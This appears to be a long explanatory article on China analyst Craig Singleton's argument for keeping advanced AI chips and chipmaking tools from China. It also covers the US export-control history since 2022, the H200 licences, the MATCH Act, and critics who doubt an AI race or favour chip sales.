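# Craig Singleton's case for denying China advanced AI computing power, and its critics

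## Who Craig Singleton is and what the dispute over AI chips is about

Craig Singleton is an American China analyst and former diplomat who argues that the United States should keep China from getting the most capable artificial intelligence chips and the machines that make them. He directs the China Program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington. His position is part of a wider policy called compute denial, which means preventing a rival from getting the processing power that AI models need, whether by buying chips, building them or renting time on them in another country. The United States has pursued some version of that policy since October 2022 through export controls, which are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a license for it. Singleton and his critics disagree about how strict those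 rules should be and whether they work.

### Singleton and his institute

Before taking up the subject, Singleton spent more than a decade in government national security posts, mostly dealing with East Asia, according to an older FDD profile, *Craig Singleton*. He briefed the White House, the military and congressional committees on North Korea and China's military expansion overseas, the profile says. CEPA, another Washington think tank, adds that he lectures at Stanford on Chinese grand strategy. Neither biography names the offices he served in.

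He often testifies before Congress, on many subjects besides chips. In October 2025 he told a Senate foreign relations subcommittee about Beijing's pressure on Taiwan, in written testimony titled *Combatting PRC Illegal, Coercive, Aggressive, and Deceptive Behavior in the Indo-Pacific* (2025). He has also testified in the current U.S. House of Representatives, alongside the security consultant William Evanina and the China scholar Rush Doshi. In March 2026 he testified about foreign money in American universities before the Senate committee that handles education. In that testimony, *Transparency and Trust* (2026), he describes his field as Chinese grand strategy, emerging technologies and military-civil fusion, which is China's policy of making civilian technology and firms serve its armed forces. His interest in military-civil fusion carries over into his view of chips, since he sees little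 separation between a Chinese company's computers and the Chinese state's.

Since February 2025, Singleton has also been a senior adviser at Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy that hired him while expanding its work on economic security. According to the firm's profile, *Craig Singleton*, he helps clients understand and reduce the risks of US-China competition. The profile names no clients, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them stands to gain or lose from chip rules.

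FDD describes itself as nonpartisan and says it was founded shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It accepts no donations from foreign governments and has advised administrations of both parties. It is generally considered hawkish, meaning that it prefers military and economic pressure on rival states to accommodation. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, calls its approach to China, Russia and Iran "confrontational". Both the left-leaning *The Nation* and *The American Conservative* have labelled it neoconservative, a term for people who want the United States to use its power actively abroad.

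FDD has a sister organisation, FDD Action, which differs partly in its tax status. FDD is a 501(c)(3), the American legal form for charities and research bodies, and can do only limited lobbying. FDD Action, founded in 2019, is a 501(c)(4), which allows much more. It helps congressional staff draft bills, endorses legislation and gives private briefings, all free of charge. It also states its goals more bluntly than a research institute normally would. FDD Action's *Advocating for a robust U.S. foreign policy* calls for a policy that "does damage to our adversaries".

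Matt Pottinger and Jack Burnham also speak for the China Program. Pottinger, its chairman, is a former journalist in China and Marine officer who was deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021. According to FDD's *Matt Pottinger*, he led the first Trump administration's shift in policy towards China. Burnham, a senior research analyst, covers China's military and its science and technology policy, and he contributed to Singleton's Taiwan testimony. The three broadly agree, but they write and speak separately, so an argument by Pottinger or Burnham is not evidence of what Singleton thinks on the same point.

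### What compute is, and who supplies it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. These chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast memory packed close beside them, because a processor sits idle while it waits for data.

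The need for so many chips comes from the way models learn. A large language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, computers feed it text in small fragments, measure how badly it predicts the next one, and nudge the parameters to shrink the error. A standard estimate of the work is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H200, the chip at the centre of the current dispute, might perform 400 trillion useful operations per second in a real training run. At that rate, one chip would need nearly 5,000 years. Ten thousand would need just under six months, and a hundred thousand less than three weeks, if engineers could keep them all equally busy. These round figures are illustrative and leave out the many experiments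 that a laboratory runs before the final training run, but they show why the quantity of chips matters so much for frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Running a finished model takes far less computation per answer, although the total grows with every user and with every model that works on a task for hours.

Companies can use AI chips without owning them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026), describes how firms rent computing power over the internet from data centres in other countries. This practice, called remote access, does not fit easily under rules written for goods that cross a border, and the House of Representatives has passed a bill to bring it under export controls.

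Denying China advanced computing power is conceivable because very few firms can supply the hardware. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips but does not make them; TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures its H200. Nvidia's main American rival is AMD. Chip factories rely on machines from a handful of toolmakers: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. China has its own chip designer in Huawei, whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's, and its own manufacturer in SMIC, but both have had to work around limits on foreign equipment.

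A step in a supply chain that so few firms control is a choke point, because cutting off access to it stops or slows everyone downstream. "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain," Chris McGuire, who led research at a congressional commission on AI before joining the Biden administration, told The Wire China, a news magazine. But several of the firms at the choke point are not American. When the first Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, companies replied that goods that had never been in the United States were not American exports. In 2020 officials turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made anywhere in the world with American technology. The rule let Washington control what TSMC could sell to Huawei.

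### The rules since 2022

In August 2022 the Biden administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China its two best chips, the A100 and the H100. On 7 October it published much broader rules covering advanced chips and the tools to make them. The rules carried a presumption of denial, meaning officials would normally refuse a licence. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had explained the aim three weeks earlier, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". The Netherlands and Japan reluctantly agreed to join in January 2023, with somewhat looser rules of their own.

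Nvidia responded by slowing the connections between chips and selling the redesigned products in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for one of its models. The Commerce Department banned both chips in October 2023. Nvidia then announced the H20, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), has less raw computing power but keeps the fast memory that helps in running models. The controls reduced Nvidia's growth in China but did not close the market. Its Chinese revenue almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to The Wire China, even as China's share of the company's sales fell from 21 to 13 percent.

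In April 2025 the second Trump administration required a licence to export the H20, which in practice stopped sales. It relented in July, and Nvidia said it would resume sales. The administration formally approved them in August on the unusual condition that the government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a separate statute bars the Commerce Department from charging fees for export licences. Beijing, meanwhile, raised security concerns about the H20 and discouraged its use.

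A larger step followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 was two years old by then, but by one estimate it was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Nellis, Freifeld and Martina (2025), in *US prepared to open up exports of Nvidia H200 chips to China*, reported that officials saw the decision as a compromise between selling China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Trump had declined to do, and selling it no American chips, which officials thought would help Huawei.

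The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a regulation in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and less powerful chips. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, a chip must have a "total processing performance" below 21,000 to qualify. This score multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second by the length of the numbers it works with. AMD's MI325X is also below the limit.

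A seller must certify that the exports will not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to users in the United States. The seller must also identify who will use the chips, including anyone renting them remotely. On their way from Taiwan, the chips must pass through an American laboratory for testing, which lets the government collect its 25 percent as a tariff on imports. This looks less like an export tax than the H20 deal did. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tang and Tran doubted that anyone could check compliance once the chips were in China, where companies can redirect hardware or hide the real user behind a shell firm.

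### Whether the chips have arrived

News reports in May 2026 said that about ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance and Tencent can each buy up to 100,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). If the other companies have the same limit, the licences cover around a million chips, close to what researchers had expected the January rule to permit.

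Far fewer have reached mainland China. Singleton had raised this possibility on the day of Trump's announcement. He told Reuters that Chinese firms wanted the H200, but the Chinese state feared hidden vulnerabilities and dependence on American suppliers, and wanted to promote domestic chips. "Washington may approve the chips, but Beijing still has to let them in," he said. McGuire, by then at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the same reporters that China would almost certainly accept them because the H200 was better than anything Chinese firms could make, but so far Singleton's caution has held up better.

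In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. The first substantial batches arrived in the following weeks, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each. Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep the rest of the hardware outside the mainland and allowed them to ship it to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. By November several large internet firms had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to the Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Ten thousand chips is a small number compared with the licences, but on the arithmetic above it is enough to train a very large model in half a year.

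On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October, but did not say why it had stopped. Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, spoke more generally of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

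The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Either the Hong Kong count is too high, or Nvidia did not book most of those chips as sales in that quarter. It seems reasonably clear that tens of thousands of H200s have entered mainland China under licence, and that Beijing's import restrictions, rather than a refusal by Washington, held back most of the rest.

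### The critics

Nvidia, other chip companies and their allies in Washington want more freedom to sell to China. Some foreign-policy analysts doubt that the United States and China are in an AI race at all, or favour restraint in dealing with Beijing. Others, many of whom work on AI safety, want the two governments to negotiate over AI's dangers. Most of these critics argue against the policy without naming Singleton.

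## China as a military and technological rival, and the doubts about a race

The case for keeping advanced computing power from China rests on four claims, which Singleton and his colleagues make in different places and with different emphasis:

1. Beijing wants to displace the United States as the leading power.
2. AI will settle much of the military and economic balance between them.
3. Through military-civil fusion, whatever Chinese civilian firms build will also serve the Chinese armed forces.
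4. An American lead in AI is therefore worth protecting.

Few critics attack all four. Most of them grant that the rivalry is real, but doubt that AI is a race anyone can win.

### Beijing's ambitions

Singleton gave a full account of his view of China in written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security in March 2025, which FDD published as *Countering Threats Posed by the Chinese Communist Party to U.S. National Security*. He argued that Xi Jinping, China's leader, wants to make the country a science superpower and calls technological innovation the "main battlefield". Singleton divided Beijing's strategy into three phases. In the first, Chinese hackers penetrate American networks. In the second, Chinese companies make American industry depend on their batteries, drones and sensors, which Beijing could withhold or sabotage in a crisis. In the third, the profits from those exports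 help pay for a stronger military.

He also saw this strategy as vulnerable because it needs continued access to American capital and advanced technology. He therefore asked Congress for "targeted export controls", screening of American investment in China, and bans on buying risky Chinese equipment, to make Beijing reconsider its behaviour.

Singleton describes China's goal as "global preeminence", which is his own reading of Xi, though a common one in Washington. At the same hearing, Rush Doshi, who had worked on China in the Biden White House, told the committee that Beijing has a grand strategy to displace the American-led order. He said it wants to overtake the United States in technology, make the world dependent on Chinese supply chains and become able to defeat American forces.

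### How much depends on AI

Singleton's testimony made more modest claims about AI than his colleagues have made in their writing. His opening statement did not mention it. The written version lists AI with quantum computing and biotechnology as fields that Xi expects to determine the balance of power. It also includes a table, based on data from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in which China leads in seven of ten strategic technologies. The United States leads in the other three, including natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. AI therefore comes across as one of the few areas where the United States is still ahead, rather than as the technology on which everything else depends.

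FDD went further two months later in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a comment to the Commerce Department on its rules for exporting AI chips. It described the rivalry as a race that "now firmly centers on artificial intelligence". Its military argument concerns "intelligentized warfare", a Chinese army doctrine in which AI would coordinate precision strikes on an enemy's command systems quickly enough to keep the enemy from deploying its forces. FDD added that the army uses AI to plan logistics and to give officers without combat experience simulated battles to command. FDD also argued that AI could make China's struggling manufacturers more productive and help them undercut American competitors.

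Pottinger made the boldest claim when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026. In FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he called AI "the pivotal technology", which will decide whether the United States and its allies or "an axis of totalitarian regimes" can lead in nearly all the others. He compared selling H200s to selling China the propulsion systems that keep American submarines quiet. He said the chips would help China in ten military fields, including nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, drones and biological warfare. This list is a forecast, as he gave no example of a Chinese weapon that American chips had already improved.

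Pottinger concentrated on chips because he thought China was doing well in most other respects. It has excellent engineers, plenty of data and cheap electricity. But it lacks computing power, and he cited Chinese developers who admit this. Lin Junyang, then a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, had said a few days earlier that because of the shortage, the chance of a Chinese company becoming the world's leading AI company within five years was at most 20 percent.

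### Military-civil fusion

Singleton told the House committee that military-civil fusion draws in universities and "ostensibly private" companies, and that Chinese military capabilities therefore advance "in lockstep with civilian progress". FDD was even more categorical in its comment, writing that fusion "will ensure the rapid weaponization of any private-sector innovation". It also pointed to a 2017 Chinese law that requires private firms to cooperate with the authorities. If that is right, selling AI chips to Alibaba is effectively selling them to the Chinese army.

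Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years of experience in China, thinks the Chinese system is far less unified than Washington imagines. In his Asia Society essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he describes Chinese AI companies as commercial rivals fighting to survive. He points out that the Chinese government knew little about what DeepSeek was doing before the company became famous in January 2025. But he accepts that the state can direct these firms when it believes critical national interests are at stake.

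Most of Singleton's point holds despite that concession. Caution about chips is justified if the army could use civilian computers and models when it wanted to. The words "any" and "lockstep" are much harder to defend, because they are accurate only if the policy works as intended. FDD cites a report of the Chinese army using DeepSeek's AI, but for non-combat duties rather than a new weapon.

### Three meanings of "race"

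People who argue about the AI race often have different contests in mind. One is to build the best model. Another is to get a country's own factories, offices and armed forces to use AI more widely. A third is to get other countries to build on its models, chips and standards. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including separate ones for adoption by national security organisations and by the wider economy.

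Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, doubts that one country will lead in every area of AI. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he expects an "asymmetric" split in which American firms keep the best models and most of the computing power, while China does better at selling cheap models abroad and putting AI into machines and factories. American firms now control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese firms roughly 10 percent. Kahl does not argue for selling chips to China, however, and warns that H200 sales could help Chinese companies gain ground where they are already strong.

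Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese officials want AI mainly as a general-purpose tool for manufacturing, health care and other sectors (Chan 2026). He thinks Beijing is not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal that worries Washington most, which is usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Chinese companies, short of chips and capital, have concentrated on making models cheaper to run and giving them away. Developers now download Chinese models from Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models, more often than American ones. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI."

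This is a good reason not to treat the best model as the only measure of success, but a weaker one to stop protecting the American lead, and Chan does not use it that way. He wants the United States to keep its edge at the frontier and keep its technology away from the Chinese military. He complains that export controls get too much attention compared with everything else the country needs to do.

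### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from two to about eight months. Graylin gives the lowest, two to three months in spring 2026, down from an earlier 12 to 14, but does not explain how he reached it. He also cites a ranking of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. But usage depends on price as well as ability, and he says the Chinese models cost about a tenth as much.

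DeepSeek's engineers judged their V4 model to be three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The engineers compared it with American models that were about half a year old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. Chinese models trailed on that index by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own set of tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

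A widely reported figure from Stanford's AI Index puts the gap between the top models at only 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That is a difference in scores, and converting it into months would require knowing how quickly scores are rising.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains that even careful estimates of China's lag depend on the method. Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American one's exactly. Suppose a Chinese model released in July scores 150, and the best American model scored 148 in December and 153 in February. The lag is seven months counting from the American model just below it and five counting from the one just above. Fitting a smooth line through each country's results,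 the method scaling01 prefers, avoids this choice.

The gap between American and Chinese models in spring 2026 seems best estimated at seven or eight months, since Epoch AI and CAISI reached similar figures with separate tests. It could be different now. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests it may be growing, because American companies use AI to speed up their work on the next models. Either side may also have strong models that outsiders haven't seen.

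### Whether a lead can last

Some supporters of chip controls believe that the first country to reach AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014. Such a lead might come from cyberattacks that disable an enemy's command systems, or from an AI that improves itself so fast that nobody else can catch up.

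Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, is sceptical of the idea of an AI race. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes him as arguing that China is behind, "but not by years", so its laboratories would probably follow soon after an American breakthrough, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Graylin makes the same comparison and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Roggeveen is less sure that the comparison settles the question, because getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War but much less in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends partly on which of those the present rivalry resembles.

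The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) explain in *The AI Race Isn't Real* why leads in AI tend to shrink. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies also learn from published papers, from researchers they hire away and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

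Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines, which depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing experience. This exception is important for Singleton's side, which wants to withhold chips and chipmaking tools. Arbel and Tokson also write that an American lead is "worth having" and that policymakers may be right to seek it through chips, lithography, data centres and electricity. They mainly oppose using the race as an excuse to skip safety regulation.

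Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argued that the value of controls depends on timing. If superintelligence were close and only the best chips could produce it, a delay of a few years might give the United States a permanent advantage. If not, strict controls would mostly cost American companies their Chinese sales. The commentary chose the second possibility because AI progress seemed to have "hit a wall". But progress continued, and within two months Anthropic and OpenAI had announced models with large gains over their predecessors. This removes the commentary's main reason for relaxing the rules, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near.

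Critics also question who benefits from talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how American technology companies have used China to argue for government contracts and against regulation. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, according to the article. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also supported research groups that shaped the Biden administration's chip policy.

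This is good evidence that companies exaggerate the race when it suits them, but it doesn't show whether China is a threat. Commercial interests are also divided on chip controls. Anthropic has called for tighter controls, while Nvidia, which has the most sales at stake, opposes them.

Analysts closer to the restraint camp object to the idea of a contest that one side must lose. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* traces the "AI race" to "winner-takes-all capitalism" and considers it a poor fit for a technology that needs cooperation across cultures. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Carnegie Endowment programme that emphasises the limits of American power, Chivvis and Kahl (2025) ask what beating China in AI would mean. These are fair challenges to the goal of "winning", but a country without that goal can still prefer not to arm a rival.

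### How large a lead Singleton needs

Singleton's argument does not seem to depend on a decisive strategic advantage. In his October 2025 testimony on Taiwan, he wrote that Xi had told the army to be ready by 2027 to "fight and win" a war over the island. He argued that until the army is strong enough, Beijing will rely on harassment and economic pressure because it believes time is on its side. He wanted Washington to prove that belief wrong. He was not writing about AI models there, but the same reasoning suggests that slowing China's military progress by a few years would be worthwhile even if China eventually caught up.

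Other supporters of controls also make their case without assuming that the race will end. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was one of two congressmen who backed chip legislation while describing an "indefinite race" with China, according to *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Although Pottinger speaks of a pivotal moment, he would be content for China to spend hundreds of billions of dollars "only to stay in second place".

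Even this smaller goal depends on the military being able to put a better model to use. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* argues that armed forces need years to absorb AI, so a short lead in models means almost nothing on the battlefield. Graylin cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old Anthropic model for operations against Iran because approval of newer ones took so long. If the Chinese army could have immediately adopted its country's best model, which was seven months behind the American frontier, its system would have been about a year more advanced than the one the Americans used. Graylin believes China approves models faster, but doesn't say by how much. Scharre (2026), a specialist in military technology, doesn't expect AI and drones to give the United States the kind of advantage it once had in stealth, because both are spreading to smaller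 states and armed groups.

A lead of several months probably matters most in cyber operations, where a new model can be useful without a new aircraft or missile to carry it. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, performed well below the newest frontier systems on cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). For drones, missiles and command systems, the case for a lasting American edge depends much more on computing power and on how quickly each military learns to use what it has.

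## What denying compute is meant to achieve, and the case for selling chips

On a briefing call in April 2026, Singleton conceded that export controls on advanced chips are imperfect and suggested that Congress judge them by whether they cause Beijing "strategic friction" and give the United States "strategic time". Friction means that Chinese developers have to use weaker chips, pay more for them and wait longer to build large data centres. Time means the months or years that the United States stays ahead as a result.

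Singleton spoke on the call with Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a former State Department adviser on technology and China. The published summary, FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), attributes some statements to one speaker and the rest to both. Singleton proposed the friction-and-time test, and Fedasiuk made most of the technical argument about Chinese chipmaking.

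The test is reasonable, because a delay can be valuable even if some chips get through. But it is easy to pass, since almost any restriction causes some friction. Singleton did not say how long a delay would justify the controls, or what result would persuade him that they had failed.

### How far behind Huawei is

The briefing measured the friction by counting chips. In 2025, according to the summary, Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascend 910Cs, its best AI chip at the time, and Nvidia shipped about five million Blackwells. That makes Huawei's output 16 percent of Nvidia's by number. But the best American chips are about five times as powerful as the best Chinese ones, according to McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, so the comparison needs an adjustment:

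800,000 ÷ 5 = 160,000 Blackwell equivalents

160,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 3.2 percent

McGuire's own figure, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, is about 5 percent. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips and that a fifth of them were from the older, weaker Hopper generation. Those two assumptions raise the result to roughly 4 percent, and the remaining difference probably comes from weaker versions of the Blackwell.

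Huawei's real share may have been much smaller. McGuire chose 800,000 as a generous assumption, twice the highest public estimate, but the briefing presented it as a count of shipments. The Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, which would lower the share to 0.8 percent. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

This is strong evidence of friction. McGuire attributes Huawei's difficulties largely to controls on chipmaking equipment, which have kept its manufacturer, SMIC, from moving beyond a generation of technology that Nvidia last used in 2020. But the comparison covers only the two companies' annual production, and Chinese developers also use foreign chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably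 supply almost half of China's AI computing power.

### Law, allies and distillation

The two briefers wanted Congress to write the controls into law. An administration can loosen a regulation as easily as tighten it, as the H200 decision had shown four months earlier. A statute would be harder to waive or reinterpret, and companies could base their plans on it. Singleton also worried that presidents would trade the controls away in negotiations with Beijing.

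Singleton wanted allies to adopt the same rules because "export controls only bite if China can't shop around." If Washington stops an American toolmaker from selling to a Chinese factory and a Japanese or Dutch competitor takes the order, the American company loses money with little effect on China.

Singleton regards distillation as another way around the controls. By training on an American model's answers, a Chinese laboratory gains some of the benefit of computing power that an American company paid for. Chip controls can't prevent this because they don't restrict access to the model, so the briefing backed a separate bill against model theft. But distillation still takes chips, as does serving the finished model to millions of users, so distillation reduces the effect of a chip shortage without removing it.

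### The MATCH Act

The bill promoted most strongly in the briefing is the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which concerns lithography machines. These machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. China can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but its chipmakers imported hundreds of older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in 2023 and 2024. Chinese engineers get finer patterns from these by printing a layer in several passes, called multi-patterning, but each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. According to the briefing, Huawei's yield, the share of chips that work, can be as low as 20 percent of TSMC's.

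DUV machines cost roughly $100 million each and need constant servicing by ASML's engineers. The briefing summary described the bill as a ban on that servicing, which could make Huawei's machines useless within a few years. Fedasiuk called stopping the sale and servicing of DUV machines "really our only way of hamstringing Huawei in the near future". Singleton's recorded comment was that Beijing was exploiting the gap between American and allied rules.

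But on the day of the call, Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) described a weaker draft. It still barred sales of ASML's most advanced DUV machines, the immersion type, anywhere in China. It also required a licence for servicing equipment at restricted factories, but dropped the requirement that officials follow a policy of refusing one. Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's sponsor offered for the House defence bill in June, kept that arrangement and would expire after five years. An administration could therefore approve licences to keep Chinese machines running. The briefers wanted a statute to remove this kind of discretion, and that discretion makes their forecast of obsolete machines much less certain.

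Fedasiuk may also have dismissed memory too quickly when he told the call that Congress had no easy way to limit China's production of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI considers that memory the main bottleneck in Huawei's production, and McGuire notes that the United States restricted its export in December 2024. The MATCH Act could worsen the shortage by stopping foreign toolmakers from supplying restricted factories of CXMT, China's leading maker of this memory. Buyers outside China would be affected too, because CXMT and another Chinese firm, YMTC, also make ordinary memory chips. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that disrupting the two firms would put more pressure on prices for computers and servers.

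The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it in April, and its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill before the year-end recess. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire expects it to pass by then. A Taiwanese news report, 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026), describes a version that would give allies 150 days to match American controls before Washington imposed its own on their companies. The June text allowed 240 days.

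Those allies object strongly. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands at a meeting of European trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The act might close the gap Singleton complains about, but it would do so by coercing the governments whose help Washington needs to enforce the rules.

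### Whether controls made China build its own chips

The most common industry objection is that controls have encouraged China to replace American technology. In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop substitutes and a larger market for them. It cites Huawei's Ascend 910, which TSMC made in Taiwan until American restrictions ended this. ITIF says Huawei then moved production to mainland China and had a slightly better version by 2022.

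Singleton and Fedasiuk replied that this reverses the order of events, since Xi's drive for self-reliance predates nearly all the controls. ITIF's own figures support them. China set up a national chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, and another of 204 billion in 2019. The Huawei example is also weaker than it looks, because many of the chips that seemed to prove China's progress may have come from Taiwan. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

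Export controls clearly didn't start China's drive to make its own chips, but they may well have sped it up. China's third state chip fund, set up in 2024, was 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. The main policy question is whether this extra effort will eventually cancel out the delay caused by the controls.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, offers the best available way to think about this. The research firm estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In the transactional one, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the strict one, Washington cracks down on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The American advantage in 2027 is about sevenfold under the first and twelvefold under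 the second. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how well China's own chip production does:

| Policy | US advantage in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US advantage in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given level of Chinese production, the strict policy leaves the United States further ahead. But if the industry is right that strictness makes Chinese production grow quickly, the comparison is between the top left of the table and the bottom right, and the advantage in 2030 is fivefold either way. The strict policy would still have given the United States a larger lead in the meantime, which would meet Singleton's test. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is more likely.

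The table also suggests that chipmaking machines matter more than chips in the long run, because they have the most influence on which column China ends up in. ITIF partly agrees and supports allied controls on the most advanced tools, arguing that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish."

### Whether sales would keep China dependent

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling to China keeps it reliant on American technology. In Rhodium's summary of the debate, he and his allies believe tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. Every Chinese company that buys from Nvidia is one fewer customer for Huawei, and Washington could threaten to cut off supplies later.

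Huang has also said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which would make the Chinese market easy to lose. The newsletter ChinaTalk answered a similar claim of his in *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, pointing out that much of China's growing chip capacity produces parts for cars and washing machines, which are useless for training AI.

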